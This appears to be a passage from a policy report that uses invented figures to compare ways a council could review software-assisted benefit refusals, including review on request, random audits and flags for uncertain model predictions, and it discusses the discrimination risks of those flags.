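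If the council reviews every refusal, it spends 6,667 hours, roughly the working year of four full-time staff, and corrects 500 mistakes. If it reviews refusals only on request, and 1,000 people ask, 200 of them with good cases, it spends 333 hours, corrects 100 mistakes and leaves the other 900 wrong refusals in place.

Review on request uses time more efficiently, taking 3.3 hours per correction against 13.3 for reviewing everyone. But the council still has to decide whether to go beyond requests. Reviewing everyone would take another 6,333 hours and correct another 400 refusals, or nearly 16 hours for each. At the ICO's figure of £35 an hour, each extra correction would cost about £554. That would be worth paying for a tenant who wrongly loses £400 a month for three months, £1,200 in total, but not for a £50 grant.

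Other assumptions lead to quite different results:

| What changes | Hours to review all | Corrected | Hours to review requests | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,667 | 500 | 333 | 100 |
| Reviewers catch only a tenth of errors | 6,667 | 100 | 333 | 20 |
| Each review takes an hour | 20,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3,000 people ask, 600 with good cases | 6,667 | 500 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 5,000 refusals are wrong, and 400 of the 1,000 requests are justified | 6,667 | 2,500 | 333 | 200 |

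If reviewers defer to the first officer and the score, as in the second row, neither policy achieves much, and the council should improve its reviewers before adding review hours. The fourth row is the most encouraging. Persuading more people who were wrongly refused to ask for a review triples the corrections, and each one still takes only 3.3 hours. In the last row a quarter of refusals are wrong, so reviewing everything takes few hours per correction, but a council with that record should stop and fix the process first.

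All these figures leave out correct refusals that reviewers wrongly overturn. This makes reviewing everyone look better than it is, because reviewers then see all 19,000 correct refusals. If they wrongly reverse 3% of them, they create 570 new mistakes while correcting 500 old ones. Under review on request, they see only 800 correct refusals, so the same 3% produces 24 new mistakes against 100 corrections. If all mistakes count equally, reviewing everyone does more good than harm only if reviewers wrongly reverse fewer than about 2.6% of correct refusals. For review on request, the limit is 12.5%.

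Not everyone will give wrong payments and wrong refusals equal weight. Wrongly paying a benefit costs the public money, but wrongly refusing one may cause the claimant to lose her tenancy. A council that cares much more about wrong refusals can tolerate a less accurate reviewer.

### Designs in between

A council can also choose which refusals to look at again. The table compares several ways to choose, using further invented assumptions explained below.

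| Design | Files examined | Hours | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review on request | 1,000 | 333 | 100 |
| Review on request, with reasons sent to everyone | 1,600 | 533 | 200 |
| Review of every refusal with serious effects | 4,000 | 1,333 | 100 |
| Thorough random audit | 600 | 570 | 30, plus any that share a cause |
| Review where the software was uncertain | 2,600 | 867 | 200 |
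| Review of every refusal | 20,000 | 6,667 | 500 |

Sending everyone notice and reasons helps people judge whether to ask for a review. The second row shows a hypothetical case in which better letters bring 600 more requests, 200 of them justified. In the Lords committee, Lord Lucas argued that employers lack the staff to explain hundreds of rejections, but that software could do it. That is true for the software's own part in a decision, but where an officer made the decision, he has to give his reasons too. Otherwise, the software could write a plausible explanation that differs from his actual reasons.

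Automatically reviewing decisions with serious effects is less efficient. Suppose 4,000 refusals put someone's home at risk, and 5% are wrong, the same share as overall. Each correction then takes as much review time as it would if the council reviewed everyone. But the corrections go to the people with most to lose, including those too ill or too busy with an eviction to ask for a review. The council has to identify these people individually, for example from rent arrears on the file, because a level set for the whole system would miss them.

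Random audits directly help few individuals. If the council spends 57 minutes on each of 600 randomly chosen refusals, and this is long enough to find every error, it should find about 30. From these it can estimate that between roughly 650 and 1,350 of the year's refusals were wrong, which it could not learn from complaints. It may also find a cause. If 12 of the 30 errors came from double wage payments, perhaps 400 of the year's wrong refusals did too. If the audit ends with a report to managers, only the 30 are corrected, but the council can also search its records for claimants with two payments in one month and reopen those claims.

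A council that sent reasons to everyone, reviewed refusals on request and ran this audit would spend about 1,100 hours, a sixth of the time it would need to review every refusal.

The remaining design directs human attention to cases where the software is unsure. *Unequal Uncertainty* measures doubt by Shannon entropy. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to one of two outcomes, then

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

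The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction measures its uncertainty. It is 0 when the predicted probability is 0% or 100%, and 1 when it is 50%. With a threshold of 0.9, every prediction between about 32% and 68% counts as uncertain. The system can then withhold the prediction, so that the officer decides unaided, or show it with a yellow warning flag.

Neither option treats everyone alike. Models tend to be less certain about groups they have less data on, and a model whose probabilities are accurate for the population as a whole can still give inaccurate ones for a particular group. Suppose the refused claimants are 18,000 long-settled tenants and 2,000 recent arrivals to the country with short records. If the model is uncertain about 10% of the settled tenants and 40% of the arrivals, it flags 1,800 tenants and 800 arrivals. The arrivals then make up 10% of those refused but about 31% of those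 flagged.

Whether that hurts the arrivals depends on what happens after a file is flagged. If 400 of the 1,000 wrong refusals are among the flagged files, and a reviewer only rereads each file, he corrects 200 of those refusals, and the arrivals may get more than their share of the corrections. If a flag leads to a month's delay and a demand for original documents, the arrivals bear more than their share of the burden. An officer may also take the flag as a warning about the person when it is about the model.

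*Unequal Uncertainty* concludes that withholding uncertain predictions and flagging them both risk unlawful discrimination in the UK, but that flagging is easier to defend as proportionate under the Equality Act 2010. Withholding predictions means that some people get an AI-assisted decision while others wait longer for one that depends more on the individual officer. The paper bases its conclusion on legal analysis of two hypothetical cases, about credit and reoffending, and does not settle whether flags improve decisions. The trial in which physicians saw traffic-light ratings gives some reason to think they do, though its warnings came from other models rather than from the system's own uncertainty.

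Flags for low confidence also miss the mistakes a system makes with high confidence. If the software treats the tenant's double payment in March as a pay rise, it may report with high confidence that she earns too much. Her file would carry no flag, and it would be reopened only if she asked or if the audit happened to include it.
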